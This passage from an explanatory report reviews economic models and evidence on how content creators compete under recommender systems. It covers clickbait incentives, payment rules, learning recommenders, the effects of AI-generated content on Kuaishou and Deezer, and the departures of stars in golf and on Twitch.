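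Below the threshold, all creators choose the same genre, but not the one that suits the average user. They randomise their quality so that the percentage change in a user's score determines the change in their chance of winning that user. The equilibrium genre maximises the sum of the logarithms of users' scores, which gives weight to badly served users because a small gain is a large percentage for them. If 70% of users are at (1, 0) and 30% at (0, 1), the genre is (0.837, 0.548). In the exposure game, two creators facing the same users chose (0.919, 0.394) at high temperatures and (1, 0) when the best match received all the exposure. The smaller group's score per unit of quality could therefore be 0.548, 0.394 or 0, depending on the model.

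Jagadeesan and colleagues also estimated the threshold for small samples of MovieLens users. It generally fell as the number of embedding dimensions rose, so they suggest that a platform can influence specialisation by changing that number. An auditor who reduces the number of dimensions to speed up the computation may also change the forecast.

### Specialising to avoid competition

Now suppose two creators compete for the users at (1, 0) and (0, 1) with ρ = 4. In the equilibrium that Jagadeesan and colleagues found, each creator makes an item of quality 0.84 in a random direction, most often close to midway between the users. Since both items have the same quality, the one that leans further towards the first user wins that user, and the other item wins the second user. Each creator therefore always wins one user, has a production cost of 0.84⁴, or about 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.5.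 With these two users, each creator's profit is 1 − 2/ρ for any ρ of at least 2. When all creators make the same genre, by contrast, competition on quality reduces their profit to zero.

Users may lose from this arrangement. In the example, the average user gets a score of 0.67. If both creators had to make the compromise genre, they would compete for both users and, on average, spend everything they earned. The average score would then be 0.75, despite the worse fit. The first outcome would rank higher in an audit that counted genres but lower in one that measured users' scores.

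The profits shrink as more creators join, because together they can't earn more than the value of all the users. A small simulated market will therefore make specialisation look more profitable than it would be on a large platform.

### Why clickbait comes with quality

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, give creators a second kind of effort that users dislike. Let q be an item's quality and g the amount of clickbait or similar tricks in it. In their simplest example, engagement is q + g, while the user's benefit is

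q − g/t + α

where t is the user's tolerance of clickbait and α is the benefit from an item that took no effort. The platform shows the most engaging item among those that the user would accept, meaning that the benefit isn't negative. A creator's payoff is

chance of being shown − (q + γg)

where γ, the cost of a unit of clickbait, is less than 1, the cost of a unit of quality.

With two creators, t = 1, α = 1 and free clickbait (γ = 0), the user tolerates one unit of clickbait in an item of no quality, and one more for each unit of quality. Each creator therefore adds as much clickbait as the user will tolerate, and can add more only by improving the content. At equilibrium, each creator chooses quality uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and sets clickbait one unit higher than quality, so the user's benefit is always zero.

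The table compares this with two other rules, assuming that creators use no clickbait when it gains them nothing.

| Platform shows | Average quality seen | Average engagement | User's average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most engaging item | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| A random item | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The item of highest quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

An auditor would place ranking by engagement first on engagement, tied for first on quality, and last on user welfare. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement always leaves users worse off than random recommendation if they all have the same tolerance and α is positive. When tolerance varies, either method can be better for users. The model may understate the harm because it assumes that users can tell in advance whether an item is worth their time. A user who recognises clickbait only after watching it could end up with negative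 utility.

In this model, the best content also has the most clickbait, because users tolerate more clickbait when the content is better. Immorlica and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users judged tweets from their own feeds. They used the author's apparent anger as a proxy for clickbait and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The rank correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, where 1 is a perfect match. Non-political tweets in the chronological feed showed no significant correlation. This is weak support for the model because likes are themselves a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, angry tweets will get more of them even if they are no better.

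Surprisingly, quality falls in the model when clickbait takes more effort to produce, because creators then spend more of their effort on clickbait. In the example, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the average quality seen from 0.67 to 0.14. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing how they rank content, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game the ranking. But the same increase in γ raises the user's average benefit from 0 to 0.08, because some of the items shown now have less clickbait than the user would tolerate. The case for publishing the formula thus depends on whether the platform wants to raise quality or users' benefit.

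Ranking by engagement can even produce less total engagement than ranking by quality would. When users differ widely in tolerance, each creator aims at one kind of user. None can expect to win much of the audience, so they invest little. Ranking by quality is an idealised alternative, as Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge, because platforms often can't observe quality directly.

### Paying for exposure or for engagement

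In the clickbait model the platform ranks by engagement, but creators earn the same from every user who sees them. In the game that Acharya and colleagues study, a creator's payoff is instead the sum over all users of

chance of being shown to the user × match with that user

The second factor makes a large difference when the recommender explores a lot. Suppose 70% of users are at (1, 0), 30% are at (0, 1), and two creators both serve the larger group. At τ = 10, a creator who switches to the smaller group loses 2% of its exposure but 55% of its engagement. High temperatures therefore favour serving the majority much more strongly here than in the exposure game. At a very low temperature, a creator does better in a niche once the majority's genre is crowded. With four creators all serving the larger group, each earns 0.175, and one who switches earns almost 0.3.

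On MovieLens data, Acharya and colleagues found that average engagement was highest at the lowest temperature they tried, 0.01, so they recommend low temperatures. But they also define a user's benefit as engagement, which makes creators' total payoff equal to users' total benefit, so their model can't represent a creator who gains at users' expense.

The next example uses made-up numbers and adapts a construction from *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, an earlier paper led by Yao. Thirty casual users get a benefit of 0.1 from a broad video and nothing from a specialist one. Ten fans get a benefit of 1 from a specialist video and nothing from a broad one. Two creators make one video each, and every user sees the better match.

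| Creators make | Exposure of each | Engagement of each | Users' total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two broad videos | 20 and 20 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 |
| One of each | 30 (broad) and 10 (specialist) | 3 (broad) and 10 (specialist) | 13 |
| Two specialist videos | 20 and 20 | 5 and 5 | 10 |

If the platform pays for exposure, both creators make broad videos, because that gets more views whatever the other does. If it pays for engagement, both make specialist videos. Users then do much better in total, although three-quarters of them get nothing. Neither payment rule produces the best outcome, which is one video of each kind.

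### How much competition can cost users

*How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* gives an upper bound on this loss when the platform shows each user the K best matches, the user picks one with some randomness, and creators are rewarded for engagement. The best possible total benefit is then always less than twice the total at equilibrium. In the example, it is 1.3 times as high. No such bound exists if creators are rewarded for exposure and users see only the best match. Under those conditions, the ratio in the example is 4.3, and it would be 34 if casual users got a benefit of only 0.01 from a broad video.

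Engagement pay limits the loss because a creator's earnings are never less than what that creator adds to users' total benefit. A creator can therefore earn a lot by serving a large neglected audience. Some loss remains because creators can also earn by taking users from each other. In the example, the second specialist earns 5 but adds no benefit, since the fans already had a video they liked.

The limit tightens as the list grows and as users' choices become more random. In the table, τ stands only for the randomness in users' choices.

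| Items shown (K) | Limit at τ = 0.1 | Limit at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 1.70 | 1.30 |

Part of this improvement comes from how the model treats randomness. It assumes that each item has a random bonus that the recommender can't predict, such as how well it suits the user's mood, and that the user picks the item with the highest total. A longer list therefore benefits users even if the added items are irrelevant. At τ = 0.5, a list of 20 completely irrelevant items gives a user an average benefit of 1.5, more than the 1 that a single perfect match provides. This makes sense if users choose based on information that the recommender lacks. If they are clicking carelessly, the model counts a benefit they never get, and the limits for longer lists are too optimistic.

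The losses in simulations were much smaller than the limit. The paper used MovieLens-1M ratings, lists of five and τ = 0.1, and let creators learn by trial and error which films to offer. At the most successful rate of experimentation, the best total found was 10% above what five creators achieved and 2% above what a hundred achieved. The search for the best total was approximate, so the true gaps may be larger. The creators also offered more drama, the most popular genre, than was best for users.

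None of this covers clickbait, because the proof needs engagement and user benefit to be identical. The paper leaves open what happens when the two are only correlated, as they probably usually are on real platforms. In the clickbait example, ranking by engagement gave users no benefit when 1.67 was achievable, so no fixed ratio of achievable to actual benefit could limit the loss.

### How steeply to reward rank

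A platform can also choose how much exposure each rank gets. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, by Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, models a creator's payoff as the exposure for the rank achieved, minus quality^ρ. When ρ is above 1, giving all exposure to the top item is best for the quality users see, but giving equal shares to all but the last is best for average quality.

In the equilibrium, creators break even on average as long as the last rank gets no exposure. Their total spending therefore equals the value of all the exposure, however the platform divides it. This explains the second result, because the division only affects how that spending is spread. At ρ = 2, two videos of quality 0.5 cost about as much as one of 0.71 and one of zero, so spreading the spending evenly gives higher average quality. When ρ is below 1, each further increase in quality costs less than the one before,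 so concentrating the spending gives higher average quality.

The following figures, calculated from their formula, are for three creators.

| Cost exponent ρ | Who gets exposure | Average quality seen | Average quality made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Top item only | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | Top two equally | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 1 | Top item only | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 1 | Top two equally | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Top item only | 0.75 | 0.50 |
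| 2 | Top two equally | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The conflict gets much worse with more creators. With a hundred creators and ρ = 2, average quality is 0.02 when the top item gets all exposure and 0.10 when exposure is shared equally. But the quality users see is 0.67 under the first rule and only 0.10 under equal sharing. A platform would need a strong reason to care about videos that hardly anyone watches to choose equal sharing.

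If the platform cares about both measures, the best rule gives all the middle ranks the same exposure and the last rank none, and it may give the first rank extra. This holds for any weighting of the two aims and any ρ, so the platform has only one number to choose. However, the model has identical creators and, like Ghosh and McAfee's, a single scale of quality for all users, so it suits a trending chart better than a personalised feed.

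### Specifying payoff, effort and harm

An auditor has to decide what creators are rewarded for before computing anything, and the answer may differ between creators on the same platform. According to *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, platforms more often reward established creators for engagement and new ones for exposure. An audit of such a platform would need to include both payoffs in the same game, and new creators would have more reason than established ones to make broad, mediocre videos.

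To list the kinds of effort, the auditor can start with the ranking formula and ask, for each reaction that earns points, how a creator could get it most easily and whether users value the result. Immorlica and colleagues give the example of Twitter, where a creator can attract reposts with comments by being offensive and plain reposts by doing careful work. If the formula counts both alike, the model needs both kinds of effort. Watch time also needs two kinds, since people may keep watching a video because it has more substance or because it is hard to stop. The auditor then needs a cost for each kind of effort and a rule for combining them, and creators' spending records are unlikely to separate the two kinds.

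An audit must measure harm by something other than the score the recommender optimises. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) calculates users' welfare from their true preferences instead of the platform's estimates, which is easy in a simulation because the modeller chose those preferences. On a live platform, someone has to ask users what they thought of the content, and even sparse answers would help distinguish quality from clickbait. The auditor must also decide whether to add up the benefits or look at each group separately. In the example with casual users and fans, paying for engagement more than triples the total benefit but leaves thirty of the forty users with nothing to watch.

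## Recommenders that keep learning, tested on AI-generated content

All the audits so far hold the share rule fixed and let creators adapt to it. Live recommenders retrain on what users watch, so the share rule adapts to creators too. This changes how much a creator gains from good work and can invalidate a forecast when creators' costs change suddenly, as they have with AI-generated content.

### Why slow learning rewards low effort

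Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, study creators who publish a new item every round and care about future exposure. In each round a user arrives, and the platform must pick a creator before it knows how good the latest items are. It relies on each creator's record, which adds up how well all that creator's past items suit this user. Under Hedge, a standard online learning algorithm, the platform shows creator i with probability

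exp(η × record of i) / sum over all creators of exp(η × record)

apart from a small part of exposure that it hands out at random. This is the softmax of the exposure games, with the creator's record in place of the current item and the learning rate η in place of 1/τ. Standard theory recommends lowering η as evidence accumulates, roughly as 1/√t after t rounds, so that no single observation can throw the algorithm off.

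Suppose producing an item of quality x costs a creator x^ρ, and a unit of exposure next round is worth δ < 1 today.

1. Today's item cannot win any exposure today, because the platform chooses before seeing it.
2. It adds at most x to the creator's record, which raises the chance of being shown in each later round by at most ηx.
3. Adding up the later rounds and discounting them, the item is worth at most ηx(δ + δ² + …), or ηxδ/(1 − δ).
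4. A creator will not pay more than that, so x^ρ ≤ ηxδ/(1 − δ), and quality is at most (ηδ/(1 − δ))^(1/(ρ−1)).

As η shrinks, so does the limit. The table sets ρ = 2 and η = 1/√t, and ignores random exposure.

| Rounds so far | Learning rate | Limit on quality, δ = 0.9 | Limit on quality, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.099 |

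These limits are generous because the derivation treats the slope of the softmax as 1, when it is actually share × (1 − share), which is never more than a quarter. But a creator who publishes daily needs 27 years to reach 10,000 rounds, so the long-run result matters less for a real platform than how much one new item changes a creator's exposure and how patient creators are.

A recommender that learns slowly may look highly competitive. If a creator's items have been better than a rival's by an average of 0.05 over 10,000 rounds, the creator has a lead of 500 in the record, which at η = 0.01 gives odds of about 148 to 1. An auditor who compared quality with exposure would conclude that the contest is very decisive and predict high effort. But making the next item better by 0.05 changes those odds by only 0.05%.

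Hedge's guarantee also holds while this happens. It ensures that the algorithm's recommendations do nearly as well, on average, as always showing the best single creator in hindsight. That comparison takes the items as given, so if every creator stops trying, the best single creator is worthless too, and the gap between the two, called regret, is zero.

Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for EXP3, an algorithm for platforms that get feedback only on what they show. They don't expect real platforms to run either algorithm exactly. A more important assumption is that the platform knows nothing about a new item except who made it. A recommender that can analyse a video's images and sound before showing it could reward some of the creator's effort immediately, which would make the incentive to produce good videos stronger than in the model.

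### Removing creators who fall short

Hu and colleagues found that if the platform raises the learning rate as a remedy, there may be no equilibrium in which all creators make the same fixed choice. They propose instead that the platform keep running Hedge but permanently stop recommending anyone who publishes an item below a set quality threshold.

The platform has to set the threshold so that staying is just worthwhile for creators. With ten equal creators, each has a one-in-ten chance of being shown in the next round. At δ = 0.9 that chance is worth 0.09 today, so the platform can demand items that cost up to 0.09 to make. If ρ = 2, it can demand a quality just under 0.3, however long it has been running. If it demanded 0.4, an item would cost 0.16, and every creator would prefer to make nothing, take today's exposure and accept removal.

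When users differ in taste, the platform also has to specify what kind of content it wants. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of user, whose embeddings are at right angles to each other. If all ten creators must aim at the average user, each user's match is only 0.71 times the quality, or about 0.21.

Another version gives each creator their own target and recommends the creator whose target best suits the user. This raises the average match to 0.67, over three times as high. The platform could achieve this by assigning both kinds of user to one creator or each kind to a different creator, so at least eight of the ten creators get no exposure. The redesign restores effort by protecting a few creators from competition, which would be hard to defend on a platform that presents itself as open to everyone.

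It also requires the platform to judge the quality of every item, including those it never shows. Hu and colleagues leave open how to do this when the platform gets feedback only on the items it shows. Permanent removal is risky when these judgements can be wrong. If the system wrongly fails 1% of good items, a creator who posts one good item a day will be removed after about 100 days on average.

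### When creators follow the platform's mistakes

A learning system can also be wrong about users, and creators then adapt to the error. Platforms have little data on each user, so they use regularisation, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. The pull is strongest where data is scarce, so the system underestimates tastes for niche content most. Regularisation therefore increases bias but reduces variance, which is how much the estimates change with random noise. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* studies how much regularisation a platform should use once creators respond.

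Suppose the catalogue has nine trend videos and one niche video, and a user's true tastes for the two kinds are 0.8 and 0.6. Regularisation multiplies each estimate by n/(n + λ), where n is the number of videos of that kind and λ is the strength of regularisation. At λ = 1, the platform's average estimates are 0.72 for trend videos and 0.30 for niche videos.

If the catalogue is fixed, this does no harm. The platform still shows a trend video and the user still gets 0.8. Regularisation even helps, because it keeps noise from making the niche video look like the better choice. But if creators can move anywhere in the space, they move to the platform's estimate of the user's tastes. Content aimed at that estimate gives the user 0.97 at λ = 1 and 0.88 at λ = 10, compared with 1 for content aimed at the user's true tastes.

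The paper proves that, for a user who prefers trend content and with enough noise in the data, the best regularisation strength, λ, grows more slowly with the size of the catalogue when creators compete than when content is fixed. On a large platform, regularisation should therefore be weaker when creators compete. In simulations with 400 such users and ten creators, the best λ was 10 or more for fixed content and between 0 and 1 for competing creators. Simulations on MovieLens and Amazon video data gave similar results. But in several of the runs on real data, users did much worse with no regularisation (λ = 0) than with a little.

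In this model, the platform estimates tastes once, creators respond, and the process ends. Retraining would not necessarily correct the error. If all the creators have moved to the platform's estimate and the platform then retrains only on their new videos, the formula gives a new estimate that points in exactly the same direction as the old one. Users' reactions to one kind of video show how much they like that kind, but the platform has to show them other kinds to find out what else they would have liked.

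### A sleep reminder that increased night use

In 2022 a Chinese video platform did show users something different, for an unrelated reason. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. The platform, which has over 400 million daily users, randomly assigned a tenth of its registered users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked the reminders higher for each of these users until that user had received one. About 18% of the assigned users received a reminder, against 2% of the others.

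Night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for about six weeks after the extra promotion ended, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. A typical user receives about 400 recommendations a day, so the platform had directly changed very little of what each user saw.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it lacked the data to correct the mistake. They call this an "inaction zone", in which routine feedback is too weak to change the system's policy. The reminders forced some exploration, users responded, and the system updated its estimate of their tastes.

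The content of feeds supports this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up 3.9% more of the feed than in the control group and anime 2.5% more, while books took up 2.4% less and cars 1.8% less. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain. These averages include the many users who never saw a reminder. If the campaign affected only the users who saw one, their increase in games was about 24%.

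Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign almost certainly caused the extra use. The evidence that retraining caused it is less direct, because Luo and colleagues infer from the feeds that the recommender was updated. They reject persuasion and novelty as explanations, since those effects should have faded once the reminders stopped. Better recommendations would explain why users watched a larger fraction of what they were shown in almost every category. A celebrity video could also have advertised related content, but that would not obviously explain such a broad increase. Another possibility is that people who stay up later see more games simply because feeds differ at night.

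Creators of game videos gained exposure and creators of car videos lost it, though neither group had done anything different. An audit with a fixed share rule would have missed these shifts, but they were only a few per cent across all the users in the campaign. That error may be tolerable in a forecast covering a few weeks.

### AI-generated content as a fall in costs

AI-generated content is a much harder test because AI tools cut the cost of making a video or song by far more than a few per cent. Suppose three creators in the Tullock contest with r = 1 each have a unit cost of 1, and one then adopts an AI tool that cuts its cost to 0.1.

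| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter's share of exposure | 33% | 90% |
| Each rival's share | 33% | 5% |
| Adopter's output (prize = 1) | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Each rival's output | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Total output | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The contest model predicts that the adopter will publish almost four times as much and take nearly the whole audience. If all three creators adopt the tool, each publishes ten times as much and each creator's share returns to a third, so the large gain in share depends on rivals not having the tool.

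Lower costs also attract newcomers. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* proves that when exposure is proportional to quality, whether a creator enters depends only on the cost of a first small unit of quality. Before the tool arrives, a newcomer in the example gains by entering if that unit costs less than 1.5. Someone who can make a poor video for almost nothing will therefore enter even if they couldn't make a good one. The paper suggests that platforms charge an entry fee and add the money to creators' rewards, which can raise average quality. But under common rank-based rewards, such as rewarding only the top k creators, a newcomer with the same costs as the existing creators can't make a profit.

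*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the Tullock contest to include AI's dependence on human work. The model measures output as a single number that combines volume and quality. AI output on a topic rises with the total amount humans have made on it, because AI trains on that work, and each side's share of attention is proportional to its output.

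In the simplest case, AI produces α times as much content as all humans combined. If α = 3, AI gets 75% of attention and humans compete for the remaining 25%. If each unit of content costs the same to make, humans cut their output by 75%.

In the first version of the model, AI is a separate competitor and humans cannot use it. This version has exactly one equilibrium if, as human content increases, AI's output grows at least as steeply as the audience does. Yao and colleagues find reassurance in a theorem that AI can change total human output by at most a constant factor. But the lower limit in that theorem falls as α rises, so the result is less reassuring if AI keeps improving.

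In the second version, any creator can switch to AI for free. When creators work on several topics whose costs depend on each other, there may be no pure equilibrium. In the paper's example, one creator switches to AI, so the other cuts back. The AI then has less human work to learn from and gets worse, so the first creator returns to making original content. The second then switches to AI, and the cycle continues. With a single topic, an equilibrium exists under a condition on how the audience and AI output grow. In it, the creators with the highest costs use AI and the rest don't.

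In simulations of this version, total human output and earnings fell as AI improved, but the few efficient creators who kept working by hand each produced and earned more. In simulations of the first version with several topics, humans moved from popular topics to niche ones once AI was strong enough, because the popular topics gave AI more human material to learn from.

Both the plain contest and this extension assume that attention follows output. Neither includes a recommender that could learn to treat AI content differently.

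### What happened on a Chinese video platform

*Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) compares AI-generated and human-made videos in the local-services channel of a large Chinese platform. Four of its authors work at Kuaishou, a video company. The platform introduced its own AI tool in early 2024, and about 35% of the channel's active creators used it between June 2024 and May 2025. AI videos made up about 30% of uploads.

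To estimate the tool's effect on output, Shi and colleagues took creators who first used it in the second half of March 2025 and followed them through April and May. They paired each with a creator who had never used it but had the same city, content category and brand tier, a similar number of followers, and similar past uploads and viewing. This produced 2,497 pairs.

The adopters posted more, with a median difference of about four videos over the two months. Creators in both groups had averaged about 8.5 uploads in the 60 days before. But total views and completed views were about the same in both groups, so adopters got fewer of each per video.

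A second comparison, of 47,288 matched pairs of viewings, suggests that users liked the AI videos less. The share of viewings that passed the platform's minimum watch time was 7.6 percentage points lower for AI videos. The share watched to the end was 2.7 points lower, even though AI videos were about half as long on average and should have been easier to finish.

This evidence is observational. Creators chose whether to use the tool, and those planning to post more would have had a good reason to choose it. Matching on past behaviour can't remove that difference in plans. Matching also discarded about three-quarters of the adopters, including many of the heaviest uploaders. The full group of adopters had averaged 20 uploads in the previous two weeks, while those who remained after matching had averaged 7. The results therefore describe fairly ordinary creators better than accounts that publish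 in very high volumes.

The labels are uncertain too. Shi and colleagues ran an outside AI detector on a small sample, and it flagged 69% of the videos labelled as AI and 24% of the unlabelled ones. They conclude that unlabelled videos are mostly human, but as many as 35% of them could be AI-generated if the detector never flags human videos and misses AI videos at the same rate in both groups. The true differences between AI and human content could then be larger than those reported.

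### Exposure per AI video fell

Exposure data test the contest model more sharply. If a fixed Tullock rule gives each AI video a weight, the ratio of an AI video's exposure to a human video's depends only on that weight. Uploading more AI videos then lowers every video's exposure by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same.

Using a year of daily data from the Chinese platform, Shi and colleagues found that the median exposure of new AI videos relative to human ones fell as the relative number of AI uploads rose, holding viewers' relative preference constant. The coefficient was −0.936 (95% confidence interval −1.089 to −0.794). This is a slope between two ratios, not an elasticity, so if AI uploads rose from 60% to 70% of the number of human uploads, the exposure ratio would fall by about 0.09. Under a fixed rule, the coefficient should be zero.

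Differences in users' tastes could explain part of the fall without any change in the algorithm, because AI videos compete hardest with each other for the users who like them. Suppose half of all users give an AI video the same weight as a human one and the other half give it a tenth as much. Raising AI uploads from 60% to 100% of the number of human uploads then lowers the exposure ratio from 0.46 to 0.42, a slope of about −0.1. A slope near −0.9 would require a much sharper split in tastes.

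Three other findings suggest that the recommender was responding. Increases in AI uploads helped predict later falls in the exposure of new AI videos (p = 0.022), while Shi and colleagues found no such pattern for human videos. Exposure also rose with viewers' preference when supply was held constant. When the researchers matched users of two algorithms on the same platform, the algorithm guided by all users' reactions showed less AI content than the one guided by each individual's reactions.

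None of this proves that supply caused the change in exposure. A large increase in AI uploads may also bring more near-copies, which a recommender would avoid showing even if viewers liked each copy equally.

On average, the share of viewings that lasted beyond the minimum time, or to the end, did not fall as AI supply grew. When supply rose by a given percentage, total views rose by a much smaller percentage for AI creators than for human creators.

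### Deezer changes the rule itself

The music service Deezer deliberately changed the share rule. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks made up only 1–3% of streams. Deezer had kept over 42 million of them out of its recommendations and also planned to let users hide AI-generated tracks from search.

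AI music's share of streams stayed low as supply grew. In April, Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gave the same range of 1–3%, with about 75,000 AI tracks arriving each day. It also reported that 85% of AI music streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically to collect royalties without real listeners. If that proportion still holds, real listening to AI tracks makes up less than 0.5% of all streams.

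Deezer credits its own measures for the low share, but the figures can't separate the effect of those measures from listeners' lack of interest, because no comparable group of users receives recommendations for AI tracks. Comparing uploads with streams also exaggerates the gap, since new uploads compete with decades of older music. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with human tracks uploaded on the same day by equally unknown artists.

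Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) later announced that the company would go further and delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had streamed for six months. In contest terms, such a track now has a weight of zero in recommendations and may be removed from the catalogue.

### Volume rose, but share did not follow

The contest model correctly predicted that cheaper production would bring more content. Its forecast for exposure failed because it gave AI and human items equal weight and kept that weight fixed.

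Giving AI content its own weight corrects part of the forecast. In the example with three creators, if each of the adopter's videos counts for a fraction w of a rival's, the adopter's cost per unit of weighted output is 0.1/w. The formula for unequal costs then gives the following results.

| Weight of an AI video (w) | Adopter's share | Adopter's output, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3.9 times |
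| 0.5 | 82% | 6.7 times |
| 0.2 | 60% | 10.8 times |
| 0.1 | 33% | 10 times |
| 0.05 | 0% | None |

At w = 0.1, the adopter publishes ten times as much as before for the same exposure. The matched creators in China showed a less extreme version of this pattern, so a contest model can reproduce it once somebody has measured w. Nobody could have measured w from viewers' reactions before the AI tool was launched, and by the time they could, w was probably already changing.

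The table also shows that a platform trying to reduce AI content can end up with more of it if the demotion is mild. In this example, cutting the weight w from 1 to 0.5 raises the adopter's output by more than 70%, because the contest becomes closer and each extra video wins more exposure. Output drops below its undemoted level only when w is close to 0.05.

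## When a star leaves: audiences that are not fixed

When a star left the live-streaming site Twitch in 2019, the other creators streamed less. A Tullock contest model predicts that they would work harder. It divides a prize whose size doesn't depend on what the players do, so when the most successful creator leaves, the others can win more of the audience.

### The prediction, and where it reverses

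Suppose a star with a unit cost of 0.5 competes at r = 1 with two rivals whose unit cost is 1. The share formula for unequal costs gives the star 60% of the exposure and each rival 20%. Total effort is 0.8V, so each rival's effort is 0.16V. If the star leaves and the audience stays, the rivals split the audience equally and each raises its effort to 0.25V, a 56% increase. Total effort still drops to 0.5V, because the rivals only partly replace the star's effort.

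Now suppose a fraction f of the audience leaves too. The prize shrinks to (1 − f)V and each rival's effort to 0.25(1 − f)V. If more than 36% of the audience leaves, this effort is less than 0.16V and the prediction reverses.

| | Each rival's exposure (% of original audience) | Each rival's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Star present | 20% | 0.16V |
| Star gone, no audience lost | 50% | 0.25V |
| Star gone, 36% lost | 32% | 0.16V |
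| Star gone, 60% lost | 20% | 0.10V |
| Star gone, 70% lost | 15% | 0.075V |

If the loss is between 36% and 60%, each rival has more viewers than before but puts in less effort. A creator with half the market gains less from an extra video, because many of the people who watch it would otherwise have watched that creator's other videos.

This gap nearly disappears in a larger market. With ten rivals instead of two, the star has 52% of the exposure and the threshold is 50%. Creators with tiny shares hardly compete with themselves, so their effort closely follows their exposure. On a large platform, the remaining creators should therefore cut back only if the audience loss roughly equals or exceeds the star's entire audience.

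### Golf, where the purse is fixed

Professional golf is closer to the contest model, because organisers set the prize money in advance. Jennifer Brown, an economist at Northwestern University, used golf to test the same prediction by asking whether golfers do worse when a star takes part. According to Sports Illustrated's *Superstar Effect* (2010), Brown's data covered the PGA Tour from 1999 until early 2010, and rivals had worse scores at the events that Tiger Woods entered. Woods did not always play the same courses, so Brown could compare a golfer's scores on a given course with and without Woods in the field, as Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* explains.

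Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse* reports that Woods's presence added an average of 0.8 strokes to other golfers' scores over a four-round tournament. The effect was strongest among top-ranked players, who had the best chance of winning the big prizes. Brown calculated that Woods won an extra $6 million as a result.

The result depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens rebuilt the dataset in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (2017) and found that golfers ranked in the top 20 scored six strokes worse in tournaments that Woods entered. Once they adjusted for the weather, the purse, the strength of the field and each golfer's record on the course, the gap was about one stroke. Most of the raw difference probably came from Woods choosing harder tournaments.

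Connolly and Rendleman disputed Brown's finding in 2014. As Babington and colleagues recount, they argued that it did not hold up after adding missing tournaments or allowing for conditions that affect a whole tournament. All the golfers at an event face the same greens and hole positions, so a hard day raises every score. Treating a hundred bad scores from one event as a hundred separate pieces of evidence therefore understates the uncertainty.

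With both changes, Babington and colleagues still estimated that top golfers scored 1.1 strokes worse over a tournament when Woods played, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 strokes better to 3.1 worse. In the first round alone, the estimate was 0.7 strokes worse and just missed significance at the 5% level. They also studied women's golf and alpine skiing, with Annika Sörenstam, Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn as the stars, and found no reliable effect on highly ranked rivals. Unranked men were more likely to finish a downhill race when Maier took part.

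So the evidence that a star discourages rivals is weak, but the reanalysis doesn't rule it out, since Brown's estimate for top golfers, 1.4 strokes, is well inside the interval. The effect may be small because golf has many prizes. The winner gets 18% of the purse and about half the field gets something, so a golfer who was sure that Woods would win could still compete for the other 82%. Scores also measure effort only indirectly, since a golfer may try harder and play worse.

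### Ninja leaves Twitch

Streaming gives a more direct measure of output, because the platform records how long each streamer is on air. In 2019 Richard Tyler Blevins, who streamed the game Fortnite under the name Ninja, left Twitch to stream only on Mixer, a rival service owned by Microsoft. *Star Wars* (Foerderer, Gutt and Greenwood, 2025) measured how the other Fortnite streamers on Twitch reacted.

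According to their summary for the blog Platform Papers, they followed streamers daily for two months before and two months after the move. They used German Fortnite streamers as the control group because, with a different language and time zone, few of their viewers also watched Ninja. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, subtracting the German group's change from the other group's leaves the effect of Ninja's departure.

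The streamers' output fell by 20.4%. Most stayed on Twitch but streamed less, and those who tried other kinds of content eventually gave it up. The average channel also lost 12.5% of its viewers, so the other streamers had not taken over Ninja's audience. Unless gains at the biggest channels offset this loss, Twitch lost more Fortnite viewing than Ninja's streams had accounted for. Foerderer and colleagues conclude that Ninja's presence had drawn Fortnite fans to Twitch, which benefited everyone who streamed the game there.

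A German control group can't rule out something that affected only English-speaking streamers at the same time, such as the start of the American school year. But Foerderer and colleagues found the same pattern when two other stars, Shroud and Disguised Toast, left the platform, so a coincidence would have had to happen three times. Output also fell further when the departing star had a larger following. If some German viewers did follow Ninja to Mixer, the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

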